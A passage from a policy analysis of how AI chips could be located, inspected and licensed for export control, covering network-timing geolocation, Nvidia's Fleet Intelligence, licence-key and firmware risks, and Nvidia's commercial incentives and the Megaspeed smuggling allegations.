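The true distance is usually much shorter than this limit because cables follow roads and coastlines, equipment along the route adds delay, and the chip takes time to respond. If the chip took 2 milliseconds to respond and the verifier didn't subtract that time, the circle's radius would grow by 200 km. Delays from network traffic vary, so a verifier can repeat the measurement many times and keep the shortest result.

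Even a wide circle can be enough for export controls. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from the southern tip of China's Hainan island, so a signal needs at least 19 milliseconds for the round trip. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a genuine reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in mainland China or Hainan, though it could still be in Singapore or in parts of Thailand or Indonesia. The task is harder near the border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in less than 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out.

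A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. A chip that answers the Kuala Lumpur landmark after 30 milliseconds might be in Guangzhou, or it might be across town on a congested network. Timing can therefore show that a chip is still in the region, but seldom that it has been smuggled, so an investigator would need other evidence before acting on a slow reply.

Several landmarks can locate a chip more precisely than one. Suppose two landmarks 150 km apart each get a reply in 1 millisecond. The chip must then be within 100 km of both, in an area about 50 km wide and 130 km long. More landmarks in different directions would shrink that area further.

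Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied these methods in detail. Voltgrid News, relying on another news site's account of that research, gives their accuracy as about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A single landmark could establish this only if it received a reply within about a third of a millisecond, so the check would need either a landmark very close to the data centre or several well-placed ones. Even then, it could not reliably distinguish between nearby data centres.

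The 20-mile figure describes what the method can achieve and is not a measurement of Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia has claimed less for its own tool. An official quoted in the Reuters report compared its accuracy with that of other internet-based location services, and Evertiq describes the aim as identifying a country or region. Nvidia's launch post explains the attestation in some detail but not how the tool measures location, or whether the chip signs the reply that the tool times. The signature is important because the timing of an unsigned reply shows only where some machine is, not necessarily where the chip is.

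Satellite positioning would be more precise, but according to Transformer, its signals are easy to fake and do not reach chips deep inside a data centre. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, therefore judged timing the most promising approach. Transformer reports that IAPS estimated a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and the upper figure is about 4 percent of the value of the servers in the Californian smuggling case.

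In the system Reuters described, Nvidia runs the landmarks, so it can decide how often to test each chip and can see the raw timings. A regulator could run its own landmarks without Nvidia's firmware key or design files if the chips answered them and the regulator could check the signatures. One demonstration with H100s used ordinary servers rented from Google as its landmarks.

### Chips that the checks miss

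Like attestation, a location check cannot show who is renting a chip. A chip rented to a Chinese company over the internet stays where its export licence requires it to be, so it would pass every check.

Chips that never report are a bigger problem for anti-smuggling work. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China. Some shipments contain 10,000 chips. Such a company doesn't need to install Fleet Intelligence, and may have disappeared before anyone asks it to. Nvidia's requirement applies to neoclouds, so it would not cover a distributor that only buys and resells hardware.

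The requirement should work better for chips that a neocloud installs and later sells. If a chip reports every day for six months and then stops, it is reasonable to ask its owner why. Repairs, network faults and storage can also stop a chip from reporting, so someone has to decide how many chips must stop, and for how long, before it is worth investigating. The check also depends on knowing how many chips the neocloud received. If an operator bought two thousand chips and enrolled only nineteen hundred, the dashboard would show none missing. Nvidia could find the gap by comparing enrolments with deliveries, although it might need the server maker's records to trace the other hundred.

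A determined owner could also try to fake reports by extracting a chip's key. To guard against this, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that chips be recognised by their physical differences rather than by a key. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, but it is hard to know how well it would work in practice until someone tests it on a large fleet. Extracting a key is much more work than not installing a monitoring program, so most smugglers have little reason to try.

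The checks still have some value despite these weaknesses. Lohn (2026), who leads a research team at CSET, told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that location verification has downsides and that smugglers may find ways around it. Lohn still thought that some burden on chip designers would probably be worthwhile, given how valuable the chips are. That seems right for checks that cost so little. A smuggler who has to keep a chip off the dashboard, or invent a reason why it isn't reporting, faces more risk than one whom nobody is checking.

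### Visits to customers' sites

Nvidia also sends people to customers' sites to check that its products remain where the rules permit them to be. In its November announcement, it promised to continue these "post-shipment verifications" but did not say how many sites it visits, how it chooses them, or whether it warns customers first.

A visitor can check things that the software can't. They can match serial numbers on the racks against shipping records, which works for Hopper and older chips too. They can also see whether the racks are empty, and whether the building has enough power and cooling for the chips that supposedly run there.

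Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a neocloud has sold 200 of its 2,000 chips, and an inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the delivery records and asks to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is about 96 percent. If the neocloud has sold only 20 chips, the chance falls to about 26 percent. The inspector has to choose from the delivery records, because a sample taken from the racks would contain only chips that were still there.

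A chip could be moved the day after a visit. Daily reports would help with this, and visits would help with chips that cannot produce signed reports. CSET compared the costs and benefits of timing and physical inspections, and similarly concluded that timing was more cost-effective but that the best system would probably combine it with a small number of inspections.

CSET's recommendation does not require the seller to carry out the inspections. When Nvidia inspects a site, it is checking its own customer, and outsiders have no published results to judge the work by. Huang testified that Nvidia had not believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company now under investigation, was diverting chips. His testimony shows how much can depend on Nvidia's judgement of a buyer. BIS could send its own inspectors instead, but Lohn describes the agency as underfunded, and it would have to choose sites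 carefully.

### The jobs Nvidia now does

Nvidia vouches for its chips whenever it certifies a device key or publishes reference values. With Fleet Intelligence, its attestation service also passes or fails each enrolled Blackwell or newer chip every day, and its staff verify chips on site. Other companies can run attestation checks with Nvidia's records, but the tool that Nvidia now requires sends its reports to Nvidia's service.

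BIS decides whether to grant an export licence and whether to audit a neocloud, while Nvidia decides which customers must report, which can be official partners, and, within the law, who receives the next shipment. If Nvidia refused to supply a neocloud because too many chips had stopped reporting, it would be both producing the results and relying on them. It has not said whether it would do this, or how many missing chips it would tolerate.

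Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent only reads data, and a failed check produces a warning on a dashboard. Nvidia does not license chips through Fleet Intelligence. A neocloud that removed the agent might lose its place in the queue for new chips, but the chips it already had would keep running at full speed.

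## How would a chipmaker issue licences, and what could go wrong with the key?

Offline licensing would give owners a stronger reason to cooperate than Fleet Intelligence does, because their chips would need new licences regularly to keep running at full speed. Two reports proposed the idea in January 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) outlined a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, described licences in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. A few months later, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version simple enough to deliver as a firmware update.

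### From request to countdown

O'Gara and colleagues follow RAND in dividing the mechanism into three parts. The licence sets how much work a chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttle limits the chip once it has used up its allowance. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's operations. Every AI chip can count these cycles, and the count closely tracks running time. RAND also considered metering energy, arithmetic operations and data transfers. Using several meters at once would make tampering harder.

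One version of the design uses a fresh random number and works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, it generates a random number and outputs it along with its identity.
2. The owner sends both to the key holder. Any channel will do, including email.
3. If the key holder approves, it signs a licence containing the chip's identity, the random number and a usage budget.
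4. The chip checks the signature with the key holder's public key, which it already stores, and confirms that the identity and number are its own.
5. The chip adds the budget to its meter and counts down as it works.
6. At zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another valid licence.

The identity prevents an owner from unlocking thousands of chips with one licence, and the random number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice.

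Petrie's main version uses serial numbers instead. The chip records the highest licence number it has used and rejects any licence whose number isn't higher. An owner can then store several licences in advance, which protects against an outage but also lets the owner stockpile them before an expected refusal. The chip must keep this record in permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and Petrie thought existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one bit, five years of 30-day licences would take 61 bits, while five years of daily licences would take 1,825.

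The example licence in Petrie's paper allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which is just under a week of running time for a chip at 1.7 billion cycles a second. A 30-day licence for the same chip would need about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles. Both periods count only the time the chip is running, so a licence that expired on a fixed date would need a clock inside the chip that the owner could not set back.

Petrie's chip does no work without a licence. RAND's chip would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance without one, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). At that speed, 10,000 chips would do the work of 100.

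### What engineers have built

In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Based on public documents, the H100 already appeared to have the main security features required. Two years later, Ansari surveyed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and still classed off-switches as plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari rated as speculative a scheme in which several parties must approve each training run.

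*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a more detailed design that moves the licence check from firmware into the circuits of future chips. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control an essential operation, such as routing data, and need a separate licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5 percent of a chip like the H100. A smuggler would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip, rather than the single check in the firmware version. Nobody has made such a chip, and Petrie acknowledges that new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace what is already in use.

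Ma, Forzani and colleagues studied the throttle in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). They were more concerned with AI systems that misbehave than with smuggled chips, but a licence could trigger the same controls. They simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted its cache, a small, fast memory. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of prompts by as much as 80 percent but had almost no effect on the writing of replies. Making the cache respond more slowly slowed the writing of replies but had almost no effect on the reading of prompts. A throttle would therefore need to combine several controls, and even an 80 percent cut is well short of RAND's 99 percent.

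Some companies already sell licences that switch on parts of their products. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock some features of a server processor. Ansari reports that RAND compared its own scheme to this product. Nvidia sells licences for its virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share a chip. Each virtual machine borrows a licence for a set period from a server run by Nvidia or the customer, and it slows down in stages if it cannot get one.

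These products show that a chipmaker can run a licensing service for data centres. However, an Intel customer without a licence loses only the optional features, and most of these customers want a working relationship with the vendor. A licence for the whole chip would have to withstand attempts to bypass it by owners who might spend millions of dollars doing so. Physical attacks have already defeated attestation on some processors, so a determined owner might both bypass a chip's licence check and fake its reports.

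### A 10,000-chip cluster on 30-day licences

Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia runs 10,000 chips, only Nvidia holds the licence key, and each licence covers 30 days of continuous running. If the neocloud spreads its renewals evenly, about 333 chips need a new licence each day.

Nvidia learns from the requests which chips are in use and which customer is renewing them, but not what the chips are computing or who is renting them. Petrie suggests that Nvidia could also ask for the chips' location and purpose in the application, but it would have only the owner's word for them. The 128-bit random number in each request takes up 16 bytes, so one round of renewals for the whole cluster would send out 160 kilobytes plus the chips' identities. Petrie's hardware design needs about 10 kilobytes per chip, or 100 megabytes for the cluster. Petrie warns that this could worry the owners of isolated data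 centres, who would have to check that nothing secret was leaving with the requests.

Suppose the neocloud secretly sells 400 of the chips to a buyer in China. The chips will stop working within 30 days unless the buyer can get new licences. But the neocloud could forward the buyer's requests along with its own, and Nvidia would see 10,000 chips renewing as usual. Nvidia would therefore still need inspections or location checks to find out which chips to refuse. Once an inspector reports the 400 chips missing, Nvidia can stop renewing their licences, and they will stop working within 30 days.

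A refusal takes effect gradually. If Nvidia stopped signing licences for the whole cluster on March 1, a third of the chips would have stopped by March 11 and the last by March 31. That would be slow in an emergency but would give the neocloud time to appeal. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) models a scheme in which the people affected by an AI agent vote on its computing budget, and a signed licence enforces the result. The paper argues that stopping an agent should mean a pause and a review with due process, not an instant shutdown. A 30-day licence allows for some of that without any additional mechanism.

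An outage at Nvidia would have the same effect as a refusal, but on every customer at once. The table compares licence lengths for this cluster, assuming evenly spread renewals and no licences in reserve.

| Licence length | Renewals per day | Longest a refused chip keeps running | Chips stopped by the end of a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10,000 | 1 day | 10,000 |
| 7 days | 1,429 | 7 days | 4,286 |
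| 30 days | 333 | 30 days | 1,000 |
| 90 days | 111 | 90 days | 333 |

Losing 1,000 chips could idle many others, because a large training run links thousands of chips and may halt when some of them drop out. If the neocloud requested each licence a week before the old one ran out, it could get through a three-day outage without losing any chips. But Nvidia's refusals would then take up to a week longer to take effect. If the neocloud had instead switched on the whole cluster on the same day and never spread out the renewals, all 10,000 licences would run out together, and an outage on that day would stop the whole cluster.

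Restarts are a bigger problem with random numbers than with serial numbers. The chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, and no licence signed earlier will match its new random number. If the data centre had a power cut while Nvidia's licensing service was down, none of the chips would run again until the service came back, even if they had just been renewed. With serial numbers, the neocloud could load licences it had stored. Petrie's hardware paper recommends backup channels such as satellite links, or carrying the requests and licences on storage devices, but these help only if the key holder can still sign.

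Frequent renewals also make the key harder to store safely. A key that signs a few firmware releases a year can stay in a vault between uses. But a million chips on 30-day licences would need about 33,000 signatures a day, far too many for staff to approve one at a time, so software would have to sign the licences on a machine that receives requests from outside.

### One key or two of three

Chipmakers have had signing keys stolen before. In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and published some of the files it stole, including two certificates, with their secret keys, that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Within days, criminals were signing malware with the keys to make it look like Nvidia's software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them so that older hardware would keep working. The certificates were for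 software on ordinary computers, not the firmware inside chips, so the theft is only indirect evidence about how well Nvidia guards its most valuable keys. But it does show how long a stolen key can stay useful when the devices that accept it are hard to update.

A smuggler who stole the licence key could sign licences for any number of chips, and the chips would accept them as genuine. Losing the key could be as serious as having it stolen, because if someone destroyed every copy, no chip could ever renew its licence. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, though each extra copy gives thieves another target.

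Chandra and colleagues argue that whoever holds the key used to sign licences has the real authority, whatever the official rules say. Petrie thought that chipmakers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. A regulator could sign the licences instead and let the chipmaker deliver them from its existing servers. The chipmaker could then delay a licence but not forge one, and the chip's owner could get a delayed licence from the regulator by email.

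Threshold signing would divide the power further. Nvidia, BIS and an agency of the importing country might each hold a share of the licence key, with any two of them able to sign. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each share has an independent 2 percent chance of being stolen in a year. A thief now needs at least two shares, and the chance of that is

**3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12 percent.**

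The first term covers the three ways to steal exactly two shares, and the second covers the theft of all three. A single key with the same 2 percent risk would be about 17 times as likely to lead to forged licences.

Requiring two of three key holders to sign also makes outages less disruptive than relying on a single holder. If each holder were independently unavailable on 2 percent of days, renewals would fail on 2 percent of days with a single holder, but on only 0.12 percent with two of three. Requiring all three to sign would cut the yearly risk of forgery to 0.0008 percent, but renewals would fail on about 6 percent of days, and any one holder could stop every chip by refusing to sign. Baker and colleagues recommend that enforcement actions need the approval of several parties, and with two of three, no single party can issue or block a licence.

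The 0.12 percent figure assumes that the thefts are independent. If the three holders all used the same model of key-storage device, one flaw might expose every share. A 0.5 percent yearly chance of such a flaw would raise the total risk to about 0.62 percent. Undetected thefts are also a problem, because a thief could take one share this year and another five years later. The holders can limit this risk by replacing their shares, which doesn't require changing the public key in the chips. Leaving aside the shared flaw, the risk over ten years would be about 1.2 percent if they replaced the shares every year and about 8.8 percent if they never did, compared with 18 percent for a single key.

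Threshold signing needs special software. According to *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), ordinary key-storage devices do not support the partial signatures that each holder would have to produce. It would be simpler for each holder to sign the licence with its own ordinary key and for the chip to count the valid signatures. The chip would then have to store three public keys, so this method would be easier to include in a new design than to add to old chips. It would also leave a record of which two parties had signed.

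### Why control of the firmware matters more

A chipmaker can keep control even if the licence key is split. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and only the chipmaker's signature on that firmware protects the key from alteration. Without any share of the licence key, a chipmaker that signs firmware alone could replace the regulator's public key with its own, release a version that never checks for licences, or release one that ignores valid licences and stops the chip.

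Nvidia has removed one of its own restrictions by mistake. In 2021 it limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Petrie thought this limit was probably harder to build than offline licensing, because the card had to recognise a particular kind of work. Weeks after the first of these cards went on sale, Nvidia released a test driver that lifted the limit in some configurations. The company said it had included internal development code by accident. A similar mistake in licensing firmware could let every chip whose owner installed it run without a licence. Nvidia could fix the next version, but the owners who most wanted to avoid licences would keep the faulty one.

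The firmware key can also be stolen, or misused by an employee. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes the same danger in cars, where a compromised signing system could spread malicious firmware to large numbers of vehicles that would accept it as valid. Suppose the firmware key, or each share of it, also has an independent 2 percent chance of being stolen each year. The table gives the chance that a thief gets enough to run chips without genuine licences.

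| Licence key | Firmware key | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | One holder | 4.0% |
| Two of three | One holder | 2.1% |
| Two of three | Two of three | 0.24% |

Splitting only the licence key removes nearly half the risk, but the total cannot fall below the firmware key's 2 percent. These figures cover only theft, not the chipmaker's own ability to override the licence check. That ability is the same in the first two rows because the chipmaker already has the firmware key.

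The chipmaker's power has some limits, because owners have to install new firmware before it has any effect. A neocloud that suspected Nvidia of planning to stop its chips could stay on the old version, but a smuggler would gladly install firmware that skipped the check. An outside verifier might notice the firmware's unfamiliar fingerprint in a chip's attestation, but a smuggled chip need not send an attestation. Nvidia would also find it hard to prove that it had not misused its key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a signature proves that a key holder approved an update, but proving that the key holder did not secretly approve another would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key.

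Some designs would take away the owner's choice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate processor that guards each AI chip and enforces rules on its use. To keep those rules current, the processor could block the chip unless the owner regularly installed new firmware, perhaps every three months. If only the chipmaker could sign that firmware, it would in effect be issuing a three-month licence, whatever happened to the official licence key. Nvidia objects to this kind of single point of control.

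Petrie's hardware design avoids the problem by building the public key for licences into the chip's circuits, where no firmware update can change it. But if the licence key were stolen, the chipmaker couldn't send out a new public key, as it could with the firmware version, and every chip already made would accept the thief's licences for the rest of its life. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would affect only one batch. The chipmaker would also still design the circuits, so it could build in a way around the check. To guard against that, outsiders would have to audit the design and take apart a sample of finished chips.

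The other option is to require several signatures on the firmware as well. The processor in the 2025 proposals would install an update only after counting enough valid signatures from different parties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that if the signers disagreed about an update as the deadline for installing one approached, a smaller group of them could extend the life of the current version to keep the chips running. To stop signers from secretly approving two conflicting versions, their signing devices could number everything they sign.

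Shared signing would be hardest to maintain when a security flaw needed an urgent fix. If Nvidia's co-signers took two weeks to read the new code, customers' chips would run with a known flaw in the meantime. If they signed without reading it, Nvidia could change the licence check as easily as if it signed alone.

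## Does a chipmaker have reason to go easy on large customers?

A chipmaker that verified or licensed its own chips would sometimes have to act against its own customers. If it reported a customer's missing chips to BIS or refused to renew the customer's licence, it could lose future orders. Nvidia also earns the same margin on a chip that a buyer later smuggles as on any other. A chipmaker might therefore search less thoroughly for violations than an outsider would, and give customers it suspected more time to explain themselves. Even if nobody at the company wanted chips to reach China, a compliance team might accept a weak explanation because the customer had a large order pending.

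### How much Nvidia has at stake in its customers

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making its products, was 74.8 percent. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, reports that Nvidia forecasts a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent for the next quarter. Nvidia therefore keeps more than $70 of every $100 of revenue before paying for research, salaries and tax, and those costs would hardly change if it made one sale fewer. The forecast assumes no revenue from AI chips for data centres in China, so smuggling indirectly gives Nvidia sales in a market where it expects to make none itself.

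A few customers provide much of Nvidia's revenue. In its filing for the quarter to July 26, Nvidia (2026) disclosed that three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of revenue in the first half of its financial year, about $78 billion in total. Five direct customers owed 70 percent of the $63 billion that Nvidia was waiting to collect. Nvidia does not name these customers, and some may be resellers, so the percentages do not show how concentrated the final users are. The split by type of customer is more helpful. In the October quarter, $60.1 billion came from "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Another $47.5 billion came from neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

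Customer concentration probably matters less for smuggling than these figures suggest. The largest cloud companies want the chips for themselves and have little reason to sell them to smugglers. The known cases mostly involve smaller firms in third countries, and Nvidia could lose any one of those without much damage. But if governments asked chipmakers to verify a limit on AI training, chipmakers would mainly be inspecting their largest customers. A customer that provided 16 percent of Nvidia's revenue brought it about $21 billion in gross profit over six months. Such a customer could threaten to buy more from AMD or design more of its own chips if Nvidia's checks became a nuisance.

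Nvidia also owns stakes in other AI companies. In July it held about $96 billion of shares and similar investments, roughly half of them in private companies. It had committed to invest another $25 billion in AI model makers, firms that finance data centres, and others. Nvidia does not say in its filing how much of this is in companies that buy its chips. Gains on these holdings made up about a sixth of its pre-tax profit for the half-year. If Nvidia cut off a customer it partly owned, it could lose the customer's orders and some of the value of its stake.

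Some of Nvidia's other commitments could cost it money if customers go out of business. It has guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of neoclouds' data-centre leases. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a site in Ohio that an affiliate of OpenAI will use. In return, the site will host almost exclusively Nvidia's hardware. The guarantees take effect as the leases begin, and Nvidia expects the first phase of construction to finish in its 2029 financial year. If a chipmaker refused licences to a tenant whose rent it had guaranteed, the tenant might default and leave the chipmaker to pay the rent.

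Nvidia has also promised to rent up to $36 billion of computing capacity from neoclouds that buy its hardware. The commitment shrinks as the neoclouds rent that capacity to others, and under some conditions Nvidia gets a share of what those tenants pay. Nvidia therefore has a financial interest in the neoclouds' tenants as well as in its own buyers. If it reported a suspicious tenant at one of these neoclouds, it could lose its share of the rent and have to rent the empty capacity itself. Nothing in the filing suggests that any of these neoclouds serves a prohibited tenant.

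### Chipmakers that use their own chips

Google and Amazon use many of the chips they design. When Google runs its own chips in its own data centres, it has no chip sale to lose by checking strictly, and it knows where the chips are. For export controls, Google may therefore be a more reliable verifier of its own chips than Nvidia is of the chips it sells.

Under a limit on AI training, however, Google would have to certify that it had not itself carried out a forbidden training run. If it also controlled the licence key, it could sign its own licences. Nvidia would risk some revenue by reporting a customer, but Google would be reporting itself and might have to abandon a model on which it had spent billions.

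Google and Amazon also rent their chips to other companies, including Anthropic, an AI developer in which both have invested. Google might be too lenient with Anthropic because it is an investor, or too strict because it is also a rival developer, and an outsider would have trouble predicting which. As a rival, it might also use its checks to learn about Anthropic's plans. Nvidia is partly in this position too, because it develops its own AI models, such as Nemotron, and has committed $29 billion to renting cloud capacity for that and other research.

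### A billion-dollar sale

A simple calculation shows why fines alone might not deter a chipmaker. Suppose Nvidia could sell $1 billion of chips to a neocloud that it has some reason to suspect. At a 70 percent margin, a little below its current one, the sale would earn $700 million. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps the civil penalty for a violation at twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars if that is higher. The most Nvidia could pay is therefore $2 billion, and its expected gain is

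**$700 million − (chance of a penalty × $2 billion).**

This is positive unless the chance of a penalty is above 35 percent. That threshold is the margin divided by the penalty multiple, so it doesn't depend on the size of the sale. At Nvidia's October margin, it would be 37 percent. Tax would lower the 35 percent threshold to 29 percent. At the 16.5 percent rate Nvidia paid in the first half of the year, the $700 million would shrink to about $585 million, but the penalty would not shrink, because US companies generally cannot deduct government penalties.

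BIS can also settle for much less than the maximum. In 2023, the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, or 27 percent of the value of the drives it had sold to Huawei (about $1.1 billion). The table shows how much the size of the penalty matters for a sale at a 70 percent margin, before tax.

| Penalty as a share of the sale | Chance of a penalty above which the sale loses money |
|---|---|
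| 27 percent (as for Seagate) | None: the sale pays even if the penalty is certain |
| 100 percent | 70 percent |
| 200 percent (the cap) | 35 percent |
| 400 percent (if Congress doubled the cap) | 17.5 percent |

BIS estimated that Seagate's penalty was more than twice its profit on the sales. But Seagate's margins were much thinner than Nvidia's, and a penalty cap based on the value of a sale is a weaker deterrent for a company that keeps most of that value as profit.

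A chipmaker that verifies its own chips can influence its chance of being penalized. Suppose, for illustration, that BIS has a 20 percent chance of discovering a diversion on its own and an 80 percent chance if Nvidia detects it and reports it honestly, and that half of all discoveries lead to a penalty for Nvidia. The chance of a penalty is then 10 percent if Nvidia misses the diversion and 40 percent if it reports it. The sale is profitable in the first case and loses money in the second. Nvidia could lower the chance of a penalty without falsifying anything, by waiting longer before asking about missing chips or by giving a customer a week's notice of a visit.

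The role could also expose the company to penalties. If Nvidia's original sale was lawful, BIS would generally have to show that Nvidia knew the buyer would divert the chips. US export rules count awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge, and BIS warns exporters not to avoid information that might be unwelcome. If daily reports showed that 400 of a customer's chips had disappeared and Nvidia sold it another thousand, the company could hardly claim ignorance. But the reports would help BIS only if Nvidia collects them, keeps them and has to hand them over, and the risk of being penalised gives Nvidia a reason to collect less.

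### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation includes a penalty as the only downside of making the sale, but executives also risk up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Few managers would take that risk to increase shareholders' profits. However, prosecutors have to prove intent, so the threat deters managers who know about smuggling much more than those who avoid finding out.

BIS can also bar a company from exporting. Customers headquartered outside the United States provided 38 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter, about $36 billion. Losing all of them for one quarter would cost about $27 billion in gross profit, so even a 3 percent chance of a ban would outweigh the $700 million. But BIS would be reluctant to impose a broad ban, because it would hurt the American companies that the controls are meant to help. Taiwanese companies build many of the servers that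 American companies use, and Nvidia estimated in its latest annual report that 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. BIS imposed a ban on Seagate but suspended it on condition that the company complied.

Damage to a company's reputation can be far more expensive than any fine. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Nvidia has lost more than $2 trillion in market value since its shares peaked in October 2026. Smuggling is only one possible cause. The chief executive resigned in the same period, and the company's value also depends on investors' expectations for AI. If smuggling accounted for even 1 percent of the fall, it cost shareholders $20 billion, nearly 30 times the profit on the billion-dollar sale. But a salesperson with a quarterly target may have left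 the company by the time a scandal breaks.

Shortages weaken the incentive to go easy on large customers most directly. ABC News reports that manufacturers have struggled to keep up with demand for AI chips. If Nvidia could immediately sell the chips to another buyer at the same price, it would lose nothing by refusing the suspicious neocloud. If the next buyer paid 2 percent less, the refusal would cost Nvidia $20 million, and a 1 percent chance of the maximum penalty would be enough to justify refusing.

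A chipmaker that refuses a sale can't always find another buyer for the chip. In 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip it had designed for China, after the US government began to require an export licence for it. Other buyers also become harder to find when a shortage ends. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer, and if supply grew faster than demand, each refusal would start to cost the company money. Checks designed during a shortage might therefore become less strict a few years later without anyone deciding to change them.

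The same reasoning applies to chip licences, except that the customer has already paid for the chip by the time its licence comes up for renewal. If the chipmaker refuses to renew, it risks losing only later orders, which other customers would take during a shortage. But the customer would lose the use of hardware it already owned, so it would resist much harder than a buyer that had only lost its place in the queue.

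With these costs included, Nvidia would expect to lose more than it gained by knowingly selling to a smuggler. The incentive to go easy on customers is stronger in routine decisions, such as how many inspectors to hire or how many questions to ask a fast-growing customer, because a company rarely faces a penalty for hiring five inspectors instead of fifty.

### From "no evidence" to "too complex"

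In May 2025, Jensen Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence" of Nvidia's AI chips being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. He argued that Nvidia's newest systems, which weigh nearly two tons, would be hard to hide. That was true of those systems, but not of the smaller servers that held most H100s. Three months before Huang's remarks, Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

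Nvidia had a commercial reason to doubt reports of smuggling. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act that month, and evidence of smuggling would have strengthened their case for mandatory location checks. Nvidia also had few ways to find such evidence, because it had not yet built Fleet Intelligence and often did not know a chip's final owner. Nvidia could truthfully have said that it did not know how much smuggling there was.

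By December 3, 2026, Huang had changed position. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, he called smuggling "too complex" for any one company to stop and admitted that, until recently, he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. He did not concede that any particular customer had diverted chips. His central claim was that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. That claim does not rule out sales to customers Nvidia had doubts about or had not questioned.

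Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She made this accusation in an opening statement, and it is not a finding. To show that Huang lied in May 2025, one would have to establish what he knew then.

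In the testimony, Huang said that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. These people may give more weight to warning signs than a sales team would. But they work for the company whose sales they would be stopping, and Nvidia created their posts only after it had become one of the most valuable companies in the world.

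### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company, is the best-documented test of Nvidia's judgement about a large customer in Asia. Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) quotes a CNN report that in three years the company went from an inactive Chinese gaming subsidiary to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips. Its origins and rapid growth were both warning signs that a supplier could have noticed without secret information.

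Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* relays reports that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, helped secure more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip imports and move 240,000 restricted chips, mostly H100s and H200s, into China. If these allegations are true, this one company's chips would amount to more than a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025.

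Dividing $7.5 billion by 240,000 chips gives about $31,000 each, roughly what an H100 cost. If both figures refer to the same purchases, nearly everything Megaspeed imported went to China, and its data centres outside China should have been almost empty. If Nvidia's visitors found large numbers of working chips in those data centres, at least one of the figures is wrong or incomplete.

Megaspeed's $7.5 billion in orders was significant but not vital to Nvidia. At its October rate, Nvidia takes in that much in about six days, though the orders would have been a larger share of its revenue when Megaspeed placed them. Nvidia could easily have given up this customer, especially when other buyers were waiting for chips.

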